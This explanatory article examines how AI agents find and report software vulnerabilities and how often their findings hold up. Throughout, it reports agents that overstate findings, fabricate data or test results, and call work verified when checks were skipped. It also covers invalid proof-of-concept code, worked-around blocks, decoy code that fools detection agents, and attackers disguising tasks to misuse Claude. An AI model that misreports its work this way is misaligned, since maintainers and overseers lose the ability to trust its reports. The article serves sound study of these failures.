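# Overconfidence, skipped validation and misleading exploit code from AI agents in security work

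## How AI agents look for vulnerabilities, and how often their findings hold up

AI agents now search software for vulnerabilities, write code to prove that the vulnerabilities exist, and report them to the software's maintainers. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as read a stranger's files or run code on a stranger's machine. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a code search or a command line, instead of giving one answer to one prompt. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent looks at the current state, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons about the result before picking the next action.

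The use of AI agents to find vulnerabilities is recent. Google's agent Big Sleep reported previously unknown flaws in real software in 2024, and in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones. The public record of vulnerabilities has also grown. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", counted 39,638 new entries in the CVE list, a public register of vulnerabilities, from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Under 3% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so nobody knows how much of the growth comes from agents.

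Three failures make it harder for a reviewer to decide whether to believe an AI agent's report. The agent can be overconfident, stating a finding more firmly than its evidence allows. It can skip a check, or report one that it never ran. It can also write exploit code whose label doesn't match what the code does.

### The path of one finding

In an invented example, programs use a small image-decoding library to display pictures from the internet. Each image file has a field that gives the length of its colour palette. A function called read_palette copies that many bytes from the file into a block of memory with room for 768.

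Somebody asks an agent to audit the library. The agent searches for places where data from a file is written to memory and finds read_palette, which doesn't check the length of the data. It hypothesizes that a file declaring a palette of 5,000 bytes will make the library write past the end of the block, an error called a buffer overflow. That would crash the program and might let the file's author run their own code. So far, the agent's only evidence is its reading of the code. The hypothesis is wrong, because another function, which the agent has not opened, rejects any file with an oversized palette before read_palette runs.

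The agent in the invented audit should next have searched elsewhere in the code for a safeguard, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex did in a real run recorded in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Codex was examining ua-parser-js, a library that identifies a visitor's browser and device from the headers of a web request. In turn 7 it located the code that reads a device name from one header, and the text pattern the library matches that name against. By turn 9 it had reasoned that the name reaches the pattern, and it began searching for a limit on the name's length. In turn 13 it found a limit, but it applied to a different header. In turn 16 it ran a crafted input and saw the match slow down sharply, which an attacker could use to tie up a server. It reported the flaw in turn 18.

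Reading code can also lead an agent to miss a real flaw. Tian and colleagues then added decoy code to the same library that appeared to clean the device name but left it unchanged. Codex assumed the name was safe and reported no finding in turn 56, although the flaw was as reachable as before.

In the image library example, the agent writes a proof of concept (PoC), a program or input meant to show that a vulnerability is real. A PoC is often a small exploit, meaning code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. An honest PoC here would be an image file that declares a palette of 5,000 bytes. But the agent could instead produce misleading exploit code. It could paste read_palette into a new test program, leave out the function that guards it, and crash the copy. It could also write a script that prints "overflow confirmed" whatever the library does. Both would be invalid PoCs because they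 report success without triggering the claimed vulnerability. An agent can also understate what its code does by presenting a working attack as analysis or as a harmless simulation.

Next the agent should run the PoC. Given the honest image file, the library would print an error and exit, which would settle whether the finding is real. But the agent may skip this test, perhaps because the library will not compile on its machine or the test takes too long. It then writes its report anyway and either leaves the test out or says that it passed. The run log, which records the agent's tool calls, their outputs and its messages, would contain no such test, but a maintainer who receives only the report cannot see that.

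An agent's report states its finding, the claim that a particular vulnerability exists in a particular place. If the agent has found only a function with no length check and, at best, crashed a copy of it, then reporting a "confirmed critical buffer overflow" is overconfident. A report that fits the evidence would say, "This function has no length check of its own, and I have not tested the library." Researchers use the term "calibration" for how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true.

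Many systems filter an agent's findings before releasing them. One kind of filter is a validator, ordinary non-AI code that tests the evidence. In this example, it would open the agent's image file with an unmodified copy of the library and check whether the library crashes. For a flaw that exposes private files, it could plant a canary, a hard-to-guess string that only a successful attack could read, and check whether the agent returns it. Another kind is a reviewer model, a second model used to judge whether the finding is true.

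Maintainers triage the reports that pass the filters, sorting them into real, false and duplicate and giving each a severity. Few people have described this work as fully as Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *curl up 2026 summary* and the posts around it, Stenberg (2026) says he spends nearly all his days on reports. He verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug was introduced, drafts a public advisory and corresponds with the reporter. A false report needs only the first of those steps, but *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that this step takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. At that rate, the invented palette report would take curl's team between one and a half and twelve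 hours of work to find a check that the agent could have found by opening one more function.

### The share of reports that prove true

Lbath and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 53,000 sources to establish what agents have achieved on real software. They measure correctness by precision, the share of reported findings that prove true, and count a finding as correct when the maintainer, vendor or independent reviewer who receives it accepts it. They chose precision because people can check every finding a system reports, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed in real software.

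The best systems now do well by this measure. In 2025, XBOW, an automated hacking agent, sent its findings to companies on HackerOne, a platform that receives vulnerability reports on their behalf. The companies judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. By May 2026, independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview. Models without restricted access can now do well too. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The testers ran it on code in production use, inside a published harness (the software that gives a model code and tools and collects its output), and 94.5% of its reports held up. Lbath and colleagues take about nine in ten as the expert level where no published figure exists for human experts.

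It is tempting to read these numbers as a steady climb from 72% to 94.5%. They come from different software and different judges, however, and an earlier system already beat XBOW's figure: maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that the research agent RepoAudit reported in May 2025. (Those were bugs, a wider class than vulnerabilities, and the difference turns out to matter a great deal.)

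The confirmed share varies far more between projects. Lbath and colleagues put it at about 5% for curl in 2025 and 97% for wolfSSL, an encryption library. These figures measure different things. The wolfSSL figure comes from the project's own post about an Anthropic security initiative, while the curl figure covers all submitted reports, including those people wrote without AI.

### What happened at curl

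The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. By July 2025 the bug bounty had paid over 90,000 US dollars for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had long considered it a success. But the quality of reports fell in 2025. About 20% of submissions were what he called AI slop, meaning worthless reports that a model had plainly written, and only about 5% of all submissions turned out to be genuine. The rest included many bad reports with no obvious sign of AI, though he often suspected it. He published a list of 21 slop reports. One of them, marked critical, warned that the code changes for a known curl vulnerability were "disclosed on the internet", even though curl is open source and all its code changes are public.

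HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but a new user can open another account, so curl decided to stop paying for reports. On 26 January, Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme would close on the 31st. At the same time, curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and from 1 March the project took reports on HackerOne again, still without rewards.

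Stenberg described an improvement in the reports sent to curl in April 2026, in *Approaching zero bugs?* and an earlier post, *High-Quality Chaos*. The confirmed rate had returned to 15 to 16%, level with 2024 or slightly above it. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI. The end of curl's bounty probably drove some careless reporters away, but people from Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and some two dozen other projects told Stenberg informally that they saw the same trend. Ending curl's bounty could hardly have improved the reports sent to the Linux kernel, so better tools must account for a good part of the change.

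On 6 May 2026 the curl project received its first report from Claude Mythos Preview. Someone with access to the model had run it for the project on 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" "a little amusing", since the AI had done the confirming itself. After some hours of review, his team judged one of the five to be a real vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false alarms among them.

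One in five is far below 90.6%, but it comes from only five findings, and curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes there in under a year. In code searched this thoroughly, few of the candidates examined are real vulnerabilities, which lowers any tool's precision. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was mainly marketing, but insisted that AI analysers in general find flaws far better than older analysers do.

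The curl project was receiving more than one security report a day, and in July its maintainers accepted none so that they could rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the project brought its next release forward because of a serious flaw reported in September. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file, though the conditions for this were hard to meet. An Anthropic employee found it with the company's new scanning service, OSS Scanner, and supplied a complete working demonstration. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

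curl enrolled in OSS Scanner the following month. On 5 November an automated email arrived that disclosed 45 security vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the verdicts. The two batches from Anthropic's tools compare as follows.

| Batch | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
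| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

For one of the four findings in the bottom right corner, the existing code was correct, and the suggested patch would have introduced the reported vulnerability.

The November batch has a precision of 11% if only vulnerabilities count, but 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real defect that curl fixed or planned to fix. Stenberg thought the reports were good but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He also noted that curl had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity, which explains some of the low precision. In October he had written that made-up reports had practically vanished since the spring, but that the models were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at grading severity.

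### What the percentages count

A precision figure therefore depends on who judges the reports, by what standard, and which reports have been assessed. XBOW had sent 1,060 reports, but the denominator includes only the 886 that were closed. Counting the open reports would put the share between about 60%, if all of them proved false, and about 77%, if all proved true. The 1,752 Mythos findings are likewise only the ones that somebody had assessed.

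The share of reports that maintainers have fixed differs from precision. Lbath and colleagues found that 165 of the 3,216 reports Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, about 5%, had led to a fix by November 2026. Of 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, 25% had. An unfixed report may well be correct and still awaiting a fix, and the two groups can differ in severity and age as well as accuracy.

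Precision does not account for missed vulnerabilities, so Codex's silence in turn 56 would not have lowered its precision. To measure misses, researchers need programs whose flaws they already know, and Tian and colleagues had 40 of these. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, detected every known vulnerability in the original programs, but 45% of them after the decoy techniques had altered the code. A team that takes a clean report from an agent as proof of safe code is relying on the agent's miss rate, which the precision studies did not set out to estimate.

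The filters matter most when judging an agent's honesty. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real, and a validator throws out 890 of the false ones and 10 of the real ones. The maintainer receives 100 reports, 90 of them true. The pipeline's precision is 90%, even though 90% of the model's own claims were false. Lbath and colleagues rate the combined output of the model and its surrounding software, so a high score can come from a model that makes few false claims or from a good filter that removes many. Anyone who runs the same model without the filter should expect a lower score, but the published figures don't show how much lower.

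Even a true finding can come with a false account of how the agent reached it. If the library in the invented example had really been vulnerable, the maintainer would have marked the report as correct, even though the agent never ran the test it claimed. Nie and colleagues argue more generally that success at the final task does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within scope (the systems and actions its operator authorised). After reviewing 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, they concluded that researchers have built agents that can act but whose behaviour nobody can yet audit.

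## Findings stated with more certainty than the evidence supports

An AI agent can overstate a finding by reporting a flaw that does not exist, exaggerating the severity of a real one, describing an attack that works only under conditions the agent invented, or presenting public information as a discovery.

### Four forms of overstatement

A model can correctly label code vulnerable while citing a flaw that does not exist, and a test that scores only the label will count the answer as a success. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 5.2 some code that loads saved machine-learning models. The code is vulnerable because a file that lists the same attribute name twice crashes the program. GPT 5.2 called the code vulnerable, but attributed this to a pointer that might refer to memory no longer in use, a problem the code did not have.

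Severity is partly a matter of judgement, so it is easy to inflate. In the November batch of curl findings, Anthropic's scanner rated one flaw medium and Stenberg's team lowered it to low. Anthropic's programme for scanning important software with Claude Mythos Preview provides larger samples. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that reviewers assessed 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws. Maintainers' ratings have been lower still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

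Invented conditions are harder to spot, since each step of the attack may be correct. A software maintainer lists four examples in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. In one report, an attacker could run code on a server by sending it a malicious cookie, but only if they already had the secret key the server uses to sign its cookies. Someone with that key has already broken in by another route. Another report's PoC called an internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards around it, much like the copied read_palette in the invented audit. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* describes a surge of AI-assisted reports at GitHub, many of which rely on unrealistic attack scenarios or include no PoC.

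The Mythos scan of curl presented three publicly documented shortcomings as vulnerabilities. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) point to a version of this error that is harder to catch in their survey of such failures, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. Projects often fix vulnerabilities without public notice. An agent that has read such a fix may report the old flaw as new, and a maintainer who searches the CVE list will find nothing to contradict the report.

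### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have also received overstated findings from AI agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. They split the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

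During that work, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it reported critical discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators therefore had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. For example, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude would list the systems it had found at a target, then wait for a person to review the list.

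These reviews seem to have been short. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving one to four hours of Claude's work. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. On those figures, the false claims prevented the attackers from fully automating the campaign but took up only a small part of their time. However, Anthropic does not estimate how long they spent on credentials that failed.

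The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack, and that the techniques it described were all off the shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model, and suspected that they wanted people to notice. The most important objection here came from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed where the model hallucinated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable its output was. Anthropic gave no count for "frequently", so the case is good evidence that an agent overstated its results in real operations, but it can't be used to estimate how often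 agents do so.

### Why agents overstate

The simplest explanation for unsupported findings is that people ask models to find flaws. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, having tried other models before. In Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its security chief Grant Bourzikas writes that a model asked to find bugs will find them, "whether the code has any or not". Most such findings are hedged with words like "possibly" or "could in theory". This cautious wording is little help to a maintainer when it covers most of the list, and someone still has to spend time on each speculative finding. Some of this noise is deliberate, because Cloudflare tunes its system to over-report so that it misses fewer bugs. Bourzikas found noticeably fewer hedged findings from Mythos Preview.

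In a 2024 experiment cited by Ding and colleagues, Ullah and colleagues found that models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code. Shahriar and colleagues have since tested the effect of prompt wording on eight newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 435 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. One prompt asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and another asked it to identify potential violations. Asking for violations made the models more likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code. On average, they flagged 20 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 18 points more of the repaired ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was 17 points on vulnerable code and 23 on repaired code.

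Crediting the code to a senior security engineer in the prompt had a similar effect. GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable samples from safe to vulnerable, but it named the real flaw in only two. For one of the other seven, it reported the imaginary pointer problem. The models in these tests saw isolated code, had no tools and could use only ten words to explain their answers, so an agent that can search a project and run its code may do better.

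Specific suggestions seem to do less harm than general ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models functions along with notes from a program-analysis tool, some of them deliberately false. A false note that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the model tended to look for the check and find it. A false note that a check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. Shahriar and colleagues, by contrast, told models only that an earlier scan had marked the code vulnerable. Six of their eight models then raised more false alarms than when they were told the scan had marked the code safe.

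The difference is probably because a model can compare a claim about a particular check with the code, while a bare label gives it nothing to compare. This fits Cloudflare's experience, where models wandered when told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository and did better when told to look for one kind of flaw in one function.

Another possible explanation is that training rewards models more for giving an answer than for admitting there is nothing to report, so they learn to produce answers. The maintainer who collected the invented conditions sees them most often when people ask an AI to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious problems, but the prompt alone could explain that.

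In the closest experiment, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers to general knowledge and mathematics questions. The models' stated confidence remained as informative as before, but they failed to use it to decide when to abstain. The training explanation predicts this, but the researchers did not vary the training, so the habit of answering anyway could have another cause. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, notes evidence that training on human ratings of answers may make a model's probabilities less accurate. The habit is not universal, since Codex returned an empty report when decoy code hid the flaw in ua-parser-js.

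Reliance on surface cues is better documented, though mostly in older models. Ding and colleagues trace the idea to a 2022 study by Chakraborty and colleagues, who found that neural networks had learned superficial features of vulnerable code instead of what the code does. A name such as memcpy, a standard function for copying memory, can lead a model to report an overflow even where the copy is safe. Researchers can test for this by rewriting code without changing its behaviour. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), such rewrites changed the predictions of two models in 49% of cases. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites six studies in which detection got worse after changes such as renaming variables or reordering code. The decoys that Tian and colleagues used against current agents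 relied on the same weakness to produce false reassurance.

Liu and Gao found little sign that models misread code. In a preliminary study, they extracted 1,257 factual claims from a DeepSeek model's step-by-step reasoning about short Python programs. None of the 337 claims about the programs' structure was wrong. When the same model audited C and C++ functions, its statements about individual lines were nearly always correct. Its errors were omissions and bad judgements, and in several cases it abandoned its own correct judgement because a note contradicted it.

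Those programs were short and entirely in view. Ding and colleagues put more weight on missing information. In their account, the model fills gaps with whatever is statistically plausible, so its description of a real path through the code can continue into one that doesn't exist. They cite a 2024 study, *Lost in the middle*, which found that models tend to overlook information placed halfway through a long input. The invented palette audit fits this explanation. The agent never opened the function that rejects oversized palettes, and it described the route from file to memory as though nothing blocked it. If gaps in knowledge are a main cause, false findings should depend on code that the agent did not read, which can be checked against the list of opened files in a run log.

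### Generated text and deduction

Ding and colleagues argue more broadly that a language model cannot replace an expert's deduction about whether an attack can work, because it generates text that only resembles such a deduction. Written-out reasoning and tools narrow the gap but do not close it. The researchers also think larger models often make the problem worse, because they describe nonexistent flaws more persuasively.

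The claim that larger models mainly produce more persuasive errors is hard to reconcile with the precision of current systems. Reviewers confirmed nine in ten of the Mythos findings they assessed. Garrity questions that rate because Anthropic's ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But more than 2,000 others were still waiting for a fix, and the withdrawn findings make up only 9% of the ledger.

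Much of the survey's experimental evidence also dates from 2022 to 2024, and its account of curl ends in January 2026, shortly before Stenberg saw the reports improve. Two of its references look misplaced. Ding and colleagues say that security agents often misuse their tools, but the title of the paper they cite is about the code that GitHub Copilot writes. They also say that renaming variables changes a model's verdict, but they cite a paper on hallucinations in code generation.

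A weaker version of the argument, that a model's text alone is not enough to establish a finding, holds up well. Cloudflare describes how Mythos Preview writes code to trigger a suspected bug, compiles it, runs it, and revises its hypothesis if the program does not behave as expected. The system's precision therefore depends on these tests as well as on the text the model generates. Ding and colleagues recommend treating a model's claims as hypotheses and testing them with ordinary software before a person reads them. They also concede that human analysts skip checks when a finding "feels right", and they call the difference between analysts and models one of degree.

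To show how much of a report rests on evidence, Ding and colleagues propose a Deductive Coverage Score. A reviewer splits the claim into the conditions that must all hold for it to be true. The score is the share of conditions for which the report gives something concrete, such as a line of code, a test input or a record of a run. The palette claim needs four:

- An outsider can supply the image file.
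- The palette reaches the copying step without an effective length check.
- A realistic file triggers the copy.
- The palette can be larger than the 768 bytes set aside for it.

The agent could cite code for the outside file and the size of the memory block but had none for the other two conditions, so its report would score 0.5. Ding and colleagues give the formula without any measurements. An agent could also get credit for a condition even if it cites the wrong line.

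### Measuring overconfidence

A team that cannot test every finding at once needs to know how reliable an agent's stated confidence is. Suppose an agent reports ten findings and gives each a 90% chance of being real. If it were well calibrated, about nine would be real. If reviewers confirm only five, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

The Brier score measures the same problem finding by finding. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one:

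$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0. In the example, each confirmed finding contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If the agent had said 50% every time, each finding would have contributed 0.25, which would also have been the average.

Saying 50% every time is accurate on average but gives a maintainer no idea where to start. Many papers nevertheless use a measure that rewards it, called expected calibration error. It groups statements by their confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Here are three ways an agent could state the same ten findings:

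| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the five real ones, 10% for the five false ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Unlike the Brier score, calibration error can favour an agent that gives all ten findings 50% confidence over one that correctly separates the real findings from the false ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can push the error towards zero by always stating its average accuracy.

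The most relevant measurements of agents come from ordinary programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct | Gap in points |
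|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 |

The reviewing agents could read the code but not see test results, so these figures describe confidence that they could not check against tests. Telling them to look for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. On one task, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. An agent told to look for bugs noticed that another function would drop the new data and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. Asking a model to find flaws makes it less sure of a patch, but it also produces false alarms about sound code.

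Other tests suggest that overconfidence grows with difficulty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of agent tasks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the most overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. Some models do well on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions, Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and two models beat the human tester. Searching for flaws in code as well tested as curl's is more like the hard tests than the easy ones, so agents are probably overconfident there too.

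There is less direct evidence from security. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three models, two of them small and dated, how likely the code they had just written was to be secure. The models were often overconfident, though they judged the security of their code better than whether it worked. *RuleForge* (2026) is closer to vulnerability detection. Its developers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score rules for detecting web vulnerabilities and plotted the scores against the rules' actual accuracy.

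Neither study measures how often the vulnerabilities that an agent calls confirmed turn out to be real. In the Mythos scan of curl, one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities was real. If "confirmed" means at least 90% sure, confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 70 percentage points, though five findings are far too few for a general estimate.

A team that keeps a record of past verdicts can correct some of this overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT's estimates to fit the actual results, which cut the calibration error to 0.01. The adjustment lowered the estimates but didn't change their order, which was poor. A correct patch from GPT had only a 58% chance of getting a higher estimate than a faulty one, compared with 50% for guessing. A security team could use the same adjustment to estimate how many of an agent's findings are real, but it would still have to test them to find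 out which ones.

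## Checks that are skipped, cut short or reported without being run

When an agent calls a finding "verified", it may have successfully attacked the real software or only read the code. It can therefore overstate its evidence just by describing its checks loosely.

### The ladder of verification

The agent in the invented palette audit wrongly claims that an oversized palette overflows the library's memory. It could check this claim in several ways, which range from weak evidence to strong. Two of them are compiling the code, which translates it into a program that a machine can run, and running a unit test, which is a short program that tests one part of the software by itself.

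| Check | What happens in the palette audit | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the code | It sees no length check in read_palette | Whether other code blocks the attack |
| The code compiled | A test program with a copy of read_palette builds without errors | Whether the program behaves as expected |
| A unit test passed | The test feeds the copy 5,000 bytes and the copy crashes, as predicted | Whether a stranger's file can reach the function |
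| The PoC ran | A script finishes and prints "overflow confirmed" | Whether the script touched the real library |
| The PoC worked on the real target and failed on a fixed version | The real library rejects the image file, so the claim collapses | For a claim that passes: how severe the flaw is |

The false claim passes every check except the last. A project's existing unit tests wouldn't have caught it either, since such tests mostly confirm that software handles normal input correctly and can all pass while a vulnerability stays open.

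The comparison with a fixed version matters because a program can crash for many reasons. Suppose the image file did crash the library, and still crashed it after somebody added a length check to read_palette. The cause would then have to be something else, such as a shortage of memory. The comparison would also expose a script that always prints "overflow confirmed", because it would print the same words for both versions.

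*cve bench*, a benchmark built from 20 known vulnerabilities, applies this rule to its own tests. Each security test must fail on the vulnerable version of the software and pass on the repaired one. Its developer had planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many official fixes included no tests. Claude Sonnet wrote the tests instead, and the developer ran each of them against both versions. A newly discovered flaw has no official fix yet, so someone has to write a trial repair before making the comparison.

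An agent can move a finding up the ladder by wording alone. Here are three ways to report the crash of the copied function:

- "A copy of read_palette crashes when it receives 5,000 bytes."
- "We reproduced the overflow in read_palette."
- "We verified an exploitable overflow in the library."

Only the first is accurate. The next drops the word "copy", and the last replaces one function with the whole library. Each change looks like ordinary editing. To place a finding on the ladder, a maintainer needs to know which command the agent ran, on which version of the software, and what the output was. The agent could still have invented the output, so auditors compare reports with run logs.

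### Anthropic's review of 886 sessions

Some of the most detailed public evidence about false claims of verification comes from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document published in June alongside the two models, examines 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly finished version. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards.)

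Anthropic had Claude search the run logs with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would raise eyebrows among colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the problems and published an example from each of five groups.

| Cluster | Count out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
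| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In the example of invented details, a user was looking for bugs in a new credential vault, which stores the secret tokens that programs use to log in to other services. Claude suspected a problem when two vaults held tokens with the same name. It wrote that the system's choice between the two tokens was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials, which would be a serious vulnerability.

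Claude had opened a test session to investigate the suspected collision but had done nothing in it. Sixty turns after the claim, the user asked whether there was any proof. Claude looked up the session and found that it contained no events. It then wrote that the word "indeterminate" "implies *we observed nondeterminism*, when the truth is *we never looked*". Claude had presented a theory as a test result, though the collision might still have been real.

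In another session, a user asked Claude to rebuild a workflow that produced a revenue report. Claude validated the arrangement of the steps, simulated the permissions and checked the data types. It was also supposed to run the workflow but did not, yet it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow straight away, and it failed.

In the remaining case, Claude ran checks, but they were too narrow. A user had just released a change to a live system and asked Claude to watch for trouble. Claude reported no errors after about six minutes, and an hour later it still saw no reason to undo the release. It had been searching for one error name while 77,000 errors accumulated under another. Claude later estimated that between 37,000 and 54,000 requests were affected, but the true number was around a million. It was counting a log entry that was never produced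 by requests that hung until the user gave up or until they hit a one-hour limit.

A security agent can make the same mistake if it searches for one kind of safeguard, finds none and reports that the code has no protection. Codex avoided this in the ua-parser-js run by testing the flaw as well as searching the code.

The counts in the table are rough. In all three cases, a person exposed the problem by running the workflow, asking for proof or questioning an odd detail. If nobody challenges a false claim, the run log may contain less evidence for the screening model to detect, so the true numbers could be higher. The screening model may also have produced false positives, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it. Many of the 886 uses probably contained no claim of verification, so the share of verification claims that were false is likely higher than 1.8%, but these figures are not enough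 to calculate it.

### Tests of honest reporting

Anthropic tested models for false reports by giving them the record of a coding session that had gone wrong and asking them to summarise the work. The sessions contained failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody had approved. Some requests were neutral, while others began by congratulating the model on a great job. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it did not volunteer the problems.

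Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, its recent predecessor, but much better than all the other Claude versions tested. The older models' rates are high partly because Anthropic picked sessions from earlier training runs where the original model had misled the user in its own summary. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often summaries are misleading in ordinary use.

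A related Anthropic test comes closer to measuring whether models report checks that they never ran. Its 500 prompts asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database, but gave it no tools to do so. The honest response was to say that the tool was missing. Mythos 5 invented a result in about 13% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.8. The prompts were unusually hard because Anthropic had selected ones on which the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed. Anthropic links the result to a general tendency of Mythos 5 to attempt an answer rather than decline, which helped it on factual questions.

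Later models do better in simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) tracks "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Across about 3,200 simulated investigations per model, Opus 5 made such claims at rates similar to or lower than those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It was also much better at admitting its own careless work. But Anthropic still found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

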